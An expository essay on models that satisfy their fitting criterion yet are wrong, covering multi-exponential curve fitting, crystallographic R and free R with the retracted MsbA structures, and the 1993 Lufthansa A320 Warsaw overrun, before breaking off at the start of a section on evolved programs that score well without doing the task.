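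Real measurements are rarely good to five digits. Kaufmann, in *Fitting a Sum of Exponentials to Numerical Data*, added random noise to 601 values of a curve with a constant background and two decay terms, with rates of 0.7 and 0.3, then tried to recover the rates. With noise of 0.01 per cent, they came out at 0.702 and 0.303. With 1 per cent, they came out at 0.72 ± 0.12 and 0.36 ± 0.18, so even the first digit was uncertain. Increasing the number of points to 2,001 cut the uncertainty in the slower rate by about half, to 0.09. Errors like this usually shrink with the square root of the number of measurements, so reducing it to 0.03 would take about 18,000.

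NIST keeps Lanczos's data to test statistical software, not to warn scientists. According to NIST's *STRD Background Information*, the collection exists because industry was worried about the numerical accuracy of such software. A program passes if it finds the certified minimum of *S*. This is a sensible test of whether software meets its specification, but a program that passed it could still give a chemist the wrong number of isotopes.

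A course text on the website Symbolab fits two exponentials to measurements of radioactivity, finds that they match far better than one, and concludes that a fast-decaying and a slow-decaying component produced the radiation. But the good fit shows only that two components are enough to describe the curve. The conclusion may well be right, because the fast component decays about twelve times as quickly as the slow one, and rates that far apart are much easier to separate than Lanczos's. The text also says that a bad fit would have implied more than two components, which is a safer inference.

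### Failures that are easier to see

Other fits meet the criterion, or seem to, but are recognisably wrong, most plainly when they include values that cannot occur. Gaspard de Prony's method of 1795, which scientists still use in modified forms, finds the rates as the roots of a polynomial, and those roots may not make physical sense. Randorithms' *exponential sum fits* (2020) points out that data that only decay can produce terms that grow, oscillate or have complex values. An amount can also come out negative, and anyone who knows that the numbers stand for quantities of a substance will see at once that this is impossible.

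Negative amounts can be correct, though. One of Varah's data sets rises and then falls, and its best fit has amounts of 1.93 and −1.46. The concentration of a drug in the blood does the same when the gut absorbs the drug while the kidneys remove it. The minus sign describes the absorption, and forbidding it would spoil a good fit. An analyst therefore has to know what a parameter stands for before calling its value impossible.

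Local minima are harder to spot. The program adjusts its starting guess step by step to reduce the error, and it may stop where small changes no longer help, even though a better fit exists elsewhere. This happens from a bad starting guess in a two-exponential example in MathWorks' *Nonlinear Data-Fitting*. For any given rates, the program can calculate the best amounts directly, so it can search over the rates alone. In the MathWorks example, this version finds the true minimum from the same bad starting rates. Careful starting values also help, but Petersson (1998) warned in *Algorithms for fitting two classes of exponential sums to empirical data* that they don't guarantee finding the true minimum.

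Sometimes two different fits tie for the smallest squared error. Varah worked out when this happens in fitting one exponential to a sum of two, and the condition is easy to satisfy. For example, exp(−*x*) + 0.1 exp(−0.01*x*) is a fast decay plus a faint, very slow one. If it is measured over all *x* ≥ 0, the single exponentials 0.94 exp(−0.59*x*) and 0.16 exp(−0.017*x*) fit it equally well, and no other single exponential fits better. The first follows the early part of the curve and the second follows the tail, and their rates differ by a factor of 35. In this case an experienced analyst would see the problem as soon as they drew the graph, because neither curve looks like the data.

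But a local minimum can also fit nearly as well as the best one. In another of Varah's examples, *S* was so flat that "almost any value" of the two rates gave an adequate fit. A graph doesn't help in that case, so the analyst has to run the program from many starting points and see whether the answers agree.

Ordinary least squares gives an error of 0.002 the same weight whether the measured value is 2.5 or 0.005. That is right for an instrument with the same absolute error everywhere, but wrong for one whose error shrinks with the reading. At *x* = 3, Varah's two-term fit gives about 0.0030 where the true value is 0.0048, which is nearly 40 per cent too low but adds almost nothing to *S*. If the late readings are as precise as the early ones in percentage terms, the fit makes almost no use of some of the best evidence available. Dividing each residual by the expected size of its error before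 squaring corrects this. An experienced analyst would probably notice the problem, provided they plotted the residuals as percentages, because on an ordinary graph the tail is too close to zero for anyone to see a gap.

None of these signs appears in Lanczos's example over the range from 0 to 1.15. The two-term law has positive amounts and decaying terms, as it should. It is very close to the best two-term fit, and its curve goes through the points. An experienced analyst might be suspicious of any sum of exponentials on principle, but would find nothing to object to in this result.

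### What can be done about it

*Bounds* are the easiest remedy. The analyst requires amounts and rates to be positive, which rules out impossible values. But if the data cannot determine an amount, a bound often just pushes it to zero, just as Dantzig's bouillon cubes went straight to their cap. This removes the strange number that would have alerted somebody, without improving the data. Bounds also don't rule out Lanczos's two-term law, because its amounts and rates are already positive.

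Prior knowledge can help much more. If a chemist knows from other evidence which isotopes are present, the rates are fixed and only the amounts have to be estimated. As Kaufmann notes, the problem then usually becomes a well-behaved linear one. Weaker knowledge can enter as a prior, a rough value for each rate with a margin around it, which the program weighs against the data. *Improving non-linear fits* (2012) used priors to fit three exponentials to simulated data. The third term was too small for the data to determine, and the paper left out results more than two standard deviations from the priors. The remaining values were bound to look reasonable because they had to be close to the priors. This isn't dishonest, but it would be a mistake to read the third rate as a measurement.

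Uncertainty estimates give a useful warning when the law has the right form. In NIST's five-digit fit, the uncertainty in an amount of 0.087 ± 0.017 shows that the chemist should not rely on the second digit. But the calculation assumes that the number of terms is correct. Varah's range of acceptable rates for the two-term fit is wide, yet it still excludes the true law, which has three rates. The analyst cannot choose the number of terms by looking for the smallest *S*, because adding a term never increases that minimum, and with noisy data the extra term may only fit the noise (overfitting again). Checking the fit against held-out data from the same stretch of the curve would not rule out Lanczos's rival law either, since the two laws agree there.

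Better algorithms have not removed the difficulty. *An Eigenfunction Approach to Conversion of the Laplace Transform of Point Masses* (2024) presents a method that recovers two decay rates in some cases where ordinary least squares fails, but calls the method's sensitivity to noise "a sobering reminder" of where the problem comes from. *Separation-free exponential fitting with structured noise* (2025) shows that the recovery problem is well posed when the noise is small enough. An algorithm can make better use of the information in the measurements but cannot add to it, and Lanczos's laws hardly differ at two decimals.

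The remaining option is to take new measurements, and *MaxEnt Queries and Sequential Sampling* describes a procedure that times each one according to what the earlier ones have left uncertain. For a signal with two exponentials, the procedure gave smaller errors in the rates, partly by sampling the slower term more often. But it also assumes a law with a given number of terms, and the best times for measuring the rates in that law may not be the best times for telling it apart from another.

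To tell two particular laws apart, one should measure where they disagree. Lanczos's pair agree up to *x* = 1.15 and then diverge, because the slowest process in the real sample has a rate of 1 and the slowest in the rival law has a rate of 1.58. At *x* = 3 the true law gives 0.0048 and the rival 0.0027, and at *x* = 5 the true value is nearly six times the rival's. Waiting is not enough, though, because an instrument that reads to two decimals would show 0.00 for both laws at these points. With a thousand times as much material, the readings at *x* = 3 would be about 4.84 and 2.67, which the same instrument could easily distinguish.

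This would rule out a slow rate of 1.58, but not every two-term law. Someone could fit a new pair of rates to the longer curve, and would then have to check whether they still matched the early readings. The experiment also depends on somebody having thought of the rival law, and a scientist whose curve already fits all the points has little reason to look for another law.

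## Protein structures that fitted the data and were wrong

Lanczos's chemist had at most six numbers to adjust, but a protein crystallographer has thousands, which together give the position of every atom in a molecule. With that many, a program can match the measurements quite closely even when nearly every atom is in the wrong place.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to know the shape because it helps to explain what the protein does. Crystallographers grow a crystal out of a huge number of identical copies and send X-rays through it. The X-rays scatter off the electrons and make a pattern of spots on a detector. Berger, in *Looking Past the Pictures*, lists amplitude and phase among the characteristics of such a wave, which are roughly its height and where it is in its cycle. The brightness of a spot gives only the amplitude. Getting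 from there to a model goes like this:

1. Measure the brightness of each spot and take the square root, which gives the amplitude.
2. Estimate the missing phases, often by locating a few heavy atoms in the crystal, such as selenium or mercury.
3. Combine amplitudes and phases into an *electron density map*, a three-dimensional picture of where the electrons are.
4. Build the chain of amino acids into the map.
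5. Calculate the amplitudes that this model would produce, and have a program shift the atoms until they are closer to the measured ones. This is called *refinement*, and it uses least squares or a relative of it.
6. Use the new model to improve the phases, look at the new map, correct the model by hand and repeat.

The last step is partly circular, because the model influences the map that the crystallographer then uses to judge it. Kleywegt (2006) warns in *Validation of protein crystal structures* that wrong features can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" in this way.

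The traditional measure of success is the *R-factor*, or *R*:

*R* = Σ | |*F*ₒ| − *k*|*F*c| | / Σ |*F*ₒ|

Here |*F*ₒ| is an observed amplitude, |*F*c| is the one calculated from the model, *k* puts the two on the same scale, and the sums run over all the spots. If three spots have observed amplitudes of 100, 60 and 40 and the model gives 90, 65 and 45, the differences add up to 20 and *R* is 20/200, or 10 per cent. *R* is zero for a perfect fit and about 59 per cent for atoms scattered at random, so a useless model has an *R* well below 100 per cent.

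### Why a low R is easy to get

Ginn (2021) points out in *Vagabond* that each atom needs at least four adjustable numbers: three for its position and one, the *B factor*, for how blurred it is. A protein with 2,000 atoms therefore has at least 8,000 parameters. The number of spots depends on the *resolution*, the size of the finest detail in the data, measured in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Kleywegt's course notes, *Types of errors* (2009), put the ratio of observations to parameters at 10 or 20 at 1 Å, between about one and three at 2 Å, and usually below one at 3 Å.

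When there are fewer observations than parameters, the data alone cannot determine the model. Crystallographers make up the shortage with *restraints*, which penalise models whose bond lengths and angles differ from those chemists have measured in small molecules.

Extra parameters, like extra terms in a decay curve, can never make the best fit worse, because the program can always leave them at values where they have no effect. *R* is closely related to the squared error, so it tends to fall as parameters are added, whether the model is correct or hopelessly wrong. The result is overfitting, as with Drela's airfoils.

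Kleywegt lists other ways to get the same improvement, including adding water molecules to the model, loosening the restraints, and discarding measurements that disagree with the model. He applied the old maxim "where freedom is given, liberties are taken" to the programs.

He and his Uppsala colleague Alwyn Jones used the maxim as the title of a 1995 paper, for which they deliberately built a wrong model of a real protein, cellular retinoic-acid-binding protein. They traced the chain backwards through the protein's density map, so almost every amino acid sat where a different one belonged. They then refined the model by standard methods until *R* was low.

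At the time, many crystallographers took an *R* below 25 per cent as a sign that a model was essentially correct. They also quoted the average B factor and how far the bond lengths and angles were from ideal. Kleywegt reported that the backwards protein looked better by these criteria than a carefully refined correct model. Good geometry was not evidence that the model was correct, because the program had been told to produce it. In a conference abstract the following year, *Au or FeS2?* (gold or fool's gold), Kleywegt and Jones called a low *R* and near-ideal geometry necessary but "hopelessly insufficient". Kleywegt later gave students the backwards model among more than a dozen genuine entries and asked them to pick it out.

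### Holding some of the data back

Brünger (1992), in *Free R value*, had already proposed a remedy, which he took from the way statisticians test their models. Before building anything, the crystallographer sets aside a small share of the spots as a test set *T*. Nobody uses these *held-out data* to adjust the model. At the end, the crystallographer applies the ordinary formula to the test set alone:

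*R*free = Σ | |*F*ₒ| − *k*|*F*c| | / Σ |*F*ₒ|, summed over *T* only

This works because every atom contributes to every spot. If the atoms are in the right places, the model will predict spots that nobody fitted. If the program has reached a low *R* by nudging misplaced atoms until their errors cancelled, there is no reason for the errors to cancel in the other spots as well, and the free *R* stays high. (Lanczos's rival law would have passed a test like this, but a backwards protein doesn't.)

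Brünger later suggested caution with any model whose free *R* is above 40 per cent. The gap between *R* and free *R* grows when a change to the model improves its fit only to the data it was adjusted to. *Standards for MicroED*, a guide to a related method that uses electrons instead of X-rays, treats a gap of substantially more than 5 percentage points as a sign that someone has pushed the refinement towards a single target.

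Cross-validation leaves some of the data out of refinement, and not everyone thinks the benefit justifies the loss. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* argues that programs now hold bond lengths and angles so close to their ideal values that the overfitting of the early 1990s, which distorted them severely, is no longer really possible. It also reports that test sets have shrunk from 10 per cent of the data or more to 5 per cent or less. The argument about distortion may be right, but the backwards protein also had good bond lengths and angles.

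### How held-out data wears out

The test set is a valid test only while it has no influence on the model. Even if nobody fits the model to the test set, each choice based on the free *R* passes a little information from the test set into the model. Suppose a crystallographer tries 20 changes, none of which makes a real difference, and chance moves the free *R* by about half a percentage point each time. The best of the 20 will on average look nearly a point better than the starting model. If the crystallographer keeps it and repeats the process the next week, the free *R* will keep falling while the model stays as wrong as it was.

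Test data can also leak in ways specific to crystals. The smallest repeating unit of a crystal often contains several copies of the protein, which makes some spots related to others. A test set picked at random will then include spots closely related to ones the program has fitted, which makes the free *R* too low. Data can also leak when a crystallographer starts from a model that someone has already refined against a very similar crystal. Dale Tronrud, in a guide to refinement software, explains that *R* and free *R* should be roughly equal before any refinement, but that equal values for a previously refined model mean the test set "is not a true test set". The crystallographer can avoid this by holding out exactly the same spots as in the earlier refinement.

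According to the International Union of Crystallography's dictionary entry *Free R factor*, crystallographers commonly stop monitoring free *R* once it has settled and use all the diffraction spots in the last rounds of refinement. That makes the final model a little better, but leaves no unused data to test it with. *Estimation of the quality of refined protein crystal structures* (2015) confirmed that people can manipulate both *R* and free *R* to make a model look better than it is.

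Other checks lose their value in the same way. One of the best is the *Ramachandran plot*, which shows the angles at which the chain twists at each amino acid. Most combinations of angles would make atoms collide, so a model with many of these forbidden combinations is probably wrong. Kleywegt considered the plot powerful because refinement programs did not usually control these angles. Once a program does control them, a good plot shows only that the program did so.

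### Five papers and one reversed sign

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang, of the Scripps Research Institute in California, and his colleague C. B. Roth published a crystal structure of MsbA, a protein from the bacterium *E. coli*. It was the first crystal structure of an ABC transporter, one of a large family of proteins that move substances across cell membranes. By the end of 2005 Chang's laboratory had published two more structures of MsbA, from other bacteria, and two of an unrelated transporter called EmrE. All five structures, three of which appeared in *Science*, were wrong.

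The spots in a diffraction pattern come in pairs, on opposite sides of the centre. Ordinary atoms make the two spots in a pair about equally bright, but heavy atoms make one slightly brighter, and which one is brighter shows whether the molecule is left- or right-handed. Chang's group converted brightnesses to amplitudes with an in-house program that swapped the two spots in each pair. Chang told Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, that just ten lines of software were responsible.

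The swapped data still gave a readable map because the heavy atoms, which supply the phases, always have two possible arrangements, each the mirror image of the other. Crystallographers try both and keep the one that gives a readable map, which is the true arrangement when the data are correct. Although this check was sensible and carried out properly, the swapped data made it select the mirror-image arrangement, which produced a mirror image of the real map.

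In *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (2009), a Princeton crystallographer deliberately repeated the mistake on two other proteins. None of the usual statistics distinguished the maps made with the correct data from those made with the swapped data. On one standard measure of phase quality, one protein, at 1.8 Å resolution, scored 73.5 per cent with the correct data and 73.6 per cent with the swapped data. The other, at 3.8 Å, scored 64.8 and 64.3 per cent.

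A person looking at a sharp map could tell if it was mirrored, because living things make their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and only right-handed ones fit a mirrored map. But the first MsbA data went no finer than 4.5 Å, and when a Princeton crystallographer blurred a 3.8 Å map to that level, it became very hard to see which way the helices turned. Chang's group built left-handed amino acids into a mirrored map. The density was also broken in the loops between helices, and the group joined the helices in the wrong order. Many of the helices lay roughly where a mirrored helix should, but essentially every atom was in the wrong place.

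### The warnings, and how they went away

The first MsbA model had an *R* of 38 per cent and a free *R* of 45, which was above Brünger's limit and a correct warning that the model was wrong. Chang and Roth plausibly attributed the high figure to disorder in the crystal, which would mean that no single model could describe all the molecules. They refined 16 copies of the model at once, each free to differ slightly from the others. This lowered the free *R* to 38 per cent and *R* to 27. It also gave the program 16 times as many parameters, at a resolution where the data were already too few, and the gap between the two figures widened from 7 points to 11. The copies fitted the data better only because the extra parameters allowed misplaced atoms to move more freely.

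Two other habits made the wrong structures appear to fit the data better. The group chose its test spots at random, although the *E. coli* crystal had eight copies of the protein in its repeating unit. In at least three of the later refinements, it also left out the weakest measurements, which are the hardest to fit. In the Princeton analysis, the same cut lowered the R-factors of the corrected structures by up to 4 points while discarding up to 32 per cent of the spots.

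Chang's group published corrected structures in 2007, so the wrong and right models can be set side by side (in per cent, and at slightly different resolutions in most cases):

| Structure | Wrong: *R* | Wrong: free *R* | Corrected: *R* | Corrected: free *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA, *E. coli* | 27 | 38 | 28 | 31 |
| MsbA, *S. typhimurium* | 28 | 33 | 34 | 36 |
| EmrE with a bound molecule | 28 | 35 | 33 | 36 |
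| EmrE alone | 32 | 35 | 34 | 36 |

In three of the four pairs, the wrong model has the better free *R*. The gap is wider in every wrong model, but it is more than 5 points in only two of them. A referee who looked up other structures at resolutions between 4.0 and 4.5 Å would have found free *R* values from 22 to 45 per cent, with an average of 33, and would have had no strong reason to object to one of 38.

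Comparison with known proteins also gave mixed results. Part of MsbA resembles a protein called HisP, whose structure had already been published. Only 44 amino acids in the wrong *E. coli* model lined up with HisP, compared with 90 in the corrected one. But the wrong *S. typhimurium* model matched HisP better than the right one did, perhaps because its builders had the known resemblance in mind. In 2002 another group published a structure of a different ABC transporter, BtuCD, that is still considered correct. Anyone who noticed that BtuCD and MsbA looked different could attribute this to their functions, since BtuCD brings vitamin B12 into the cell and MsbA sends material out.

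Chang gave a simpler reason for missing the error. He had thought the software as trustworthy as a social security number, and told Gawrylewski, "I didn't question it then." The later structures should have given the group a chance to find the error, since each had its own experimental phases. But the same fault affected both proteins, and the group read each new MsbA map with the previous structure in mind, so the agreement between the papers was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The Princeton analysis suggested that the group had cared more about getting the free *R* into a publishable range than about checking how well the model fitted the map, and that the importance of the results had outweighed doubts about their accuracy.

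Outsiders had less evidence to work with, because for some of the structures the group deposited only one atom per amino acid, which rules out most independent checks. It did the same with the corrected structures. A cheap experiment might have settled the matter. Crystallographers can grow a protein with selenium in one kind of amino acid, methionine, and check whether the selenium appears where the model places the methionines. The group had instead soaked finished crystals in osmium, mercury and arsenic compounds, which don't mark any particular place in the chain.

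The error lasted five years. In 2006 Dawson and Locher published the structure of Sav1866, another exporter from the same family as MsbA, and the two structures were too different for both to be right. Tate raised the problem with EmrE the same year. Chang's group traced the fault to the conversion program and retracted the three *Science* papers in December 2006 and the other two in 2007. *Structures of ABC transporters* calls the determination of MsbA careless. That seems a fair description of the refinement, but anybody could have made the swap itself.

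The swap was also an ordinary malfunction, since the program was supposed to keep the pairs in order and did not. The later programs met their specifications. The phasing programs found consistent phases, and the refinement programs found models that fitted the amplitudes. An R-factor could not have revealed the inversion, because a molecule and its mirror image produce the same amplitudes except for the tiny differences that the faulty program had reversed.

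### What crystallographers have to show today

The Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), which runs the public archive of structures, now produces a validation report for each entry. Its guide to the X-ray reports, updated in September 2025, explains the main indicators. wwPDB recalculates the free *R*, so readers need not rely on the depositor's figure. The *clashscore* is the number of unusually close pairs of atoms per thousand atoms. The report also gives the share of amino acids with forbidden angles in the Ramachandran plot, with unusual side chains, or with a poor fit to the density map.

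Each figure comes with two percentile ranks, one against the whole archive and one against structures of similar resolution. The wwPDB report on an entry at 1.38 Å, for example, ranks the free *R* against about 130,700 structures overall and about 2,900 at nearly the same resolution. Reports for older X-ray structures have also been public since 2014, and wwPDB has a public server where crystallographers can test a model before depositing it. *eLife*, *The Journal of Biological Chemistry* and the journals of the International Union of Crystallography require authors to submit the report with their manuscript, according to wwPDB.

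This might not have stopped the first MsbA paper. A free *R* of 38 per cent would have ranked badly at 4.5 Å, but not at the very bottom, and nobody can calculate clashes or Ramachandran angles properly from one atom per amino acid. The reports are much better at finding local faults in higher-resolution structures. Even there, as Kleywegt cautioned, most of the checks find unusual features, and somebody then has to look at the map to decide whether each one is a mistake or a real feature of the protein.

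Some mistakes still get through. *Errors in structural biology are not the exception* discusses a model of shikonin, a plant compound, bound to an enzyme of the virus that causes Covid-19. The surrounding enzyme has B factors of about 50, but every shikonin atom has a B factor of exactly 20, as if the shikonin were held much more firmly than the pocket it sits in. The uniform value looks more like a setting that somebody forgot to change than a measurement.

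## An airliner whose software did not register the landing

The errors in Chang's protein structures lasted for years because hardly anyone could see them. The pilots of Lufthansa flight 2904 knew within seconds of touching down that something was wrong, but their aircraft still ran off the end of the runway.

The Airbus A320 left Frankfurt for Warsaw on 14 September 1993 with 64 passengers and six crew. Poland's official investigators, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, reconstructed the flight almost second by second in their *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The captain at the controls had not flown for 90 days, and this was the last leg of his check. The captain examining him sat in the right-hand seat and was in command.

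A cold front was crossing the airport as the crew arrived, bringing a heavy shower. Pilots ahead of them had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explains that pilots who expect windshear often fly faster, because an aircraft that suddenly loses airspeed near the ground also loses lift. The normal approach speed for this aircraft's weight was 130 knots. The crew aimed for about 20 knots more, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, and a late gust added to that. At 50 feet they were flying at nearly 159 knots.

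The control tower had told the pilots to expect a light wind from ahead and to the right. By touchdown the front had turned the wind round, and the flight recorder shows a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the landing limit of 10. This increased the aircraft's speed over the ground even further.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
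| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots (315 km/h) | Right main wheels touch |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main leg registers contact |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
| About 13 | 1,830 m | 136 knots | Wheel brakes start to work |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
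| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | End of runway |
| 34 | 2,890 m | 58 knots | Embankment |

The pilot steered right to avoid the embankment, but the aircraft's nose turned while it kept sliding in the same direction. The impact killed the captain in command and broke open the fuel tanks. A passenger in the front row, who had a fractured vertebra and had probably lost consciousness, died in the smoke. The other 63 passengers got out, most of them seriously injured.

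### What counted as being on the ground

An A320 has three means of slowing down on a runway. *Ground spoilers* are panels that rise from the top of the wings and destroy the wings' lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. *Thrust reversers* redirect the engines' exhaust forwards. The wheel brakes provide the remaining deceleration if the tyres grip the runway.

Spoilers and reversers can be deadly in the air. In May 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed out of Bangkok, and the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's designers guarded against this by locking both devices until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor detects that directly, so they used proxies:

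- The spoilers, once selected, extended if the shock absorbers in both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers, once selected, deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- The wheel brakes normally worked once the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 80 per cent of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated. (Elsewhere the Commission gives this threshold as 72 knots too.)

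An aircraft in flight has no weight on its wheels and nothing to spin them, so these were sensible signs of a landing. At Warsaw the aircraft was on the runway for nine seconds without producing them:

1. The crew expected a crosswind from the right and lowered the right wing into it, a normal technique. The aircraft touched down banked by about 3 degrees, and only the right shock absorber was compressed.
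2. It weighed almost 59 tonnes, but at that speed, with the flaps fully down, the wings still carried most of this. Clive Leyman, who had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, estimated in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996) that the wheels bore about 9 tonnes when the nose came down. Compressing both shock absorbers took 12.6, so keeping the wings level would not have been enough. Leyman put the delay in a level landing at about four seconds.
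3. The spoilers would have removed the lift, but they could not extend until the weight was on the wheels or the wheels were spinning.
4. The wheels did not spin up, because the runway was under several millimetres of water and three of the four main tyres were worn. At high speed and under a light load, such tyres ride on the water instead of gripping the surface, which is called *aquaplaning*. The left wheels were at best barely touching the runway anyway.
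5. The wheel brakes also depended on the speed of the wheels, so they did not work either.

The aircraft therefore continued down the runway with very little to slow it until it had lost enough speed, and so enough lift, for its weight to compress the left shock absorber. The spoilers and reversers then worked as designed.

### The assumption that failed

No component had malfunctioned, so comparing the system with its specification could not have revealed this gap. Four years later, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997), by the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, described where such gaps come from. Zave sums up the paper's view of the environment, the part of the world in which a system has to work, by writing that for requirements "it is the only thing".

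Zave and Jackson separated three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* still gives to its students. A *requirement*, R, describes the world as the customer would like it to be. *Domain knowledge*, D, describes the world as it is whatever the machine does. A *specification*, S, describes how the machine must behave, and can mention only things that the machine and the world share, such as a switch or a sensor reading. (R is the part of the intention that somebody has written down.) The specification is good enough if

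D, S ⊢ R

where ⊢ means that R can be deduced from what stands on the left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, which writes E for D, insisted that the deduction must go through "with no further knowledge of the environment". His example was a lift. The controller cannot see the car, only a sensor at each floor, so the argument that the car will stop in the right place depends on statements about where the car is when a sensor comes on and how far it travels after the motor goes off. If one of those statements is missing, the deduction fails on paper and someone can ask about it.

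For the A320 the parts look like this:

| Part | Statement | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Spoilers and reversers never deploy in flight | Met |
| R2 | When the pilots select them on the runway, they deploy at once | Not met for nine seconds |
| D1 | In flight, there is no load on the shock absorbers and the wheels are not turning fast | True |
| D2 | The sensors measure load and wheel speed correctly | True |
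| **D3** | **On the runway, the aircraft's weight compresses both shock absorbers and its wheels spin up** | **False** |
| S | Spoilers and reversers deploy when selected and the conditions listed above hold | Met |

R1 follows from D1, D2 and S, and it held throughout. R2 also depends on D3, which is true of nearly every landing. Stricter conditions protect R1 but make R2 fail more often, because a rule that requires more evidence of a landing will miss more real ones. According to Leyman, the later A330 and A340 required only one main leg and the nose wheel to be on the ground. That rule would have unlocked the spoilers and reversers about six seconds and 500 metres earlier.

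Lecturers use a simpler version of the case. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, give the false assumption as "Moving on runway iff wheels turning" ("iff" means "if and only if") and describe the reversers as depending on the wheels alone. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, gives the same assumption and credits Jackson with the example. In the official account, the reversers depended on the shock absorbers, not the wheels, and the left shock absorber would have been uncompressed on a dry runway too. The simpler version is still not far wrong, because if the wheels on both sides had spun up, the spoilers would have extended, and the weight this put on the legs would probably have released the reversers.

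### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking a system against what somebody has written down, and *validation* means checking what was written down against the world. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, splits each into two questions. To verify a system, engineers ask whether the program satisfies S, and whether S satisfies R if D is true. To validate it, they ask whether they have found all the relevant requirements, and whether they have found and understood all the relevant facts about the world.

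The landing logic passes verification on both counts. The software did what its specification required, and the specification would deliver both requirements if D3 were true. The logic fails validation because D3 is not always true. Easterbrook notes that checking a program against a precise specification could conceivably be automated. Such a check would not have exposed the A320's problem, because the specification does not mention water on the runway. Someone who knows about wet runways and worn tyres has to read D3 and object to it, so D3 has to be written down. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, likewise found that validation depends heavily on such knowledge.

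The pilots' manual did not make clear that the software could only infer a touchdown from signals from the landing gear's legs and wheels. In a passage reprinted in Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, the manual says that the spoilers extend automatically "At MLG touch down", meaning when the main landing gear touches the ground. Ladkin proposed listing every such item twice, once as the real condition and once with "sensed" in front of its name. Seeing both "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown" makes a reader more likely to ask when they might differ.

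### How much the logic was to blame

The Commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" after they heard about the windshear, but added that the aircraft's design and gaps in the manual had also affected what they did. The crew had switched off their weather radar; the crew of the aircraft ahead had seen the front on theirs. Their instruments showed the tailwind, both on a wind display and as a difference of about 20 knots between airspeed and ground speed. They discussed the change in the wind but did not act on it. They landed fast and far down the runway when they could have gone around for another approach. The Commission also thought the examining captain had given his colleague too much freedom.

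The crew also had poor information. The tower's wind data were out of date, and the recorded airport bulletin forecast no significant change. Lufthansa's manual allowed 20 extra knots in windshear, compared with 15 in Airbus's, and did not explain how to work out the longer landing distance. Poland's official guide for pilots did not mention the embankment.

Leyman tried to put numbers on the dispute by modelling the landing and changing one thing at a time:

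| Change | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| Tailwind within the 10-knot limit | 2,955 m |
| Normal wet-runway grip, but the same delay | 2,910 m |
| No delay in spoilers and brakes | 2,745 m |
| No more than 20 knots of extra airspeed at 50 feet | 2,700 m |

By these figures, fixing either the logic or the airspeed would have kept the aircraft on the runway. But Leyman had to guess some of the aerodynamic values, and the 55-metre margin from fixing the logic is too small to rely on. His text gives 2,510 metres, which would leave a larger margin, but in his table that figure also assumes normal grip. He saw little use in singling out one cause, but said the high speed was, if anything, the more likely one because it came first. He had worked on this landing gear and might be expected to defend it, but he also criticised the logic because it worked only up to 23 knots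 above the normal approach speed. That left a Lufthansa pilot who followed the manual in gusty weather only 3 knots to spare.

High speed and standing water make it hard to stop on a runway, and these same conditions kept the spoilers and brakes from working. A system for stopping an aircraft should not be least available when the pilots need it most, even if it seems fair to blame the crew for bringing the aircraft in too fast.

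### Why the pilots could not put it right

The pilot at the controls pressed the brake pedals just after the first contact, found that nothing happened and asked the other captain to help. The pilots knew that they were not slowing down but could not override the locks on the spoilers and reversers, whereas Norbert Wiener's factory owner could have stopped the line but did not know that he should.

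The pilots also misread the cause. According to the Commission, the bounce of the right leg had given them the impression that both legs were down. If they had known the left wheels were still off the runway, they could have levelled the wings to bring them down, or gone round again, but neither is obvious to someone who thinks the aircraft has landed and the brakes have failed. They could also have switched off the anti-skid system to bypass the wheel-speed condition for the brakes, though braking wheels that were riding on water would probably have achieved little. They had very little time to work this out. The aircraft covered 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, in the nine seconds before the left leg registered, and 970 metres were left when the wheel brakes began to work.

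The Commission asked Airbus to look into letting crews use spoilers and reversers in an emergency whatever the sensors indicated, and to consider allowing more reverse thrust. It asked Lufthansa to add landing distances for fast approaches to its manual, and the Polish authorities to improve their weather reporting and include the embankment in the guide. Letting pilots override the lock would weaken its protection against selecting reverse thrust too early.

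Leyman understood from informal contacts that Lufthansa temporarily advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, which reduces the lift that kept the weight off the wheels. Leyman also understood that Airbus later added logic that removes part of the lift as soon as the aircraft touches down, but leaves enough for the crew to abandon the landing safely. Removing only part of the lift on a false signal does much less harm than deploying full spoilers would, so the software can respond to weaker evidence that the aircraft has landed.

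## Automated search that scores well without doing the task

Four years after the Warsaw accident, the software researcher Robert Feldt used a computer to evolve a program for stopping aircraft. A plane that lands on an aircraft carrier hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program has to vary the pressure on the drums so that the plane stops quickly but smoothly. The computer ran each candidate program in a simulator and scored it by the mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

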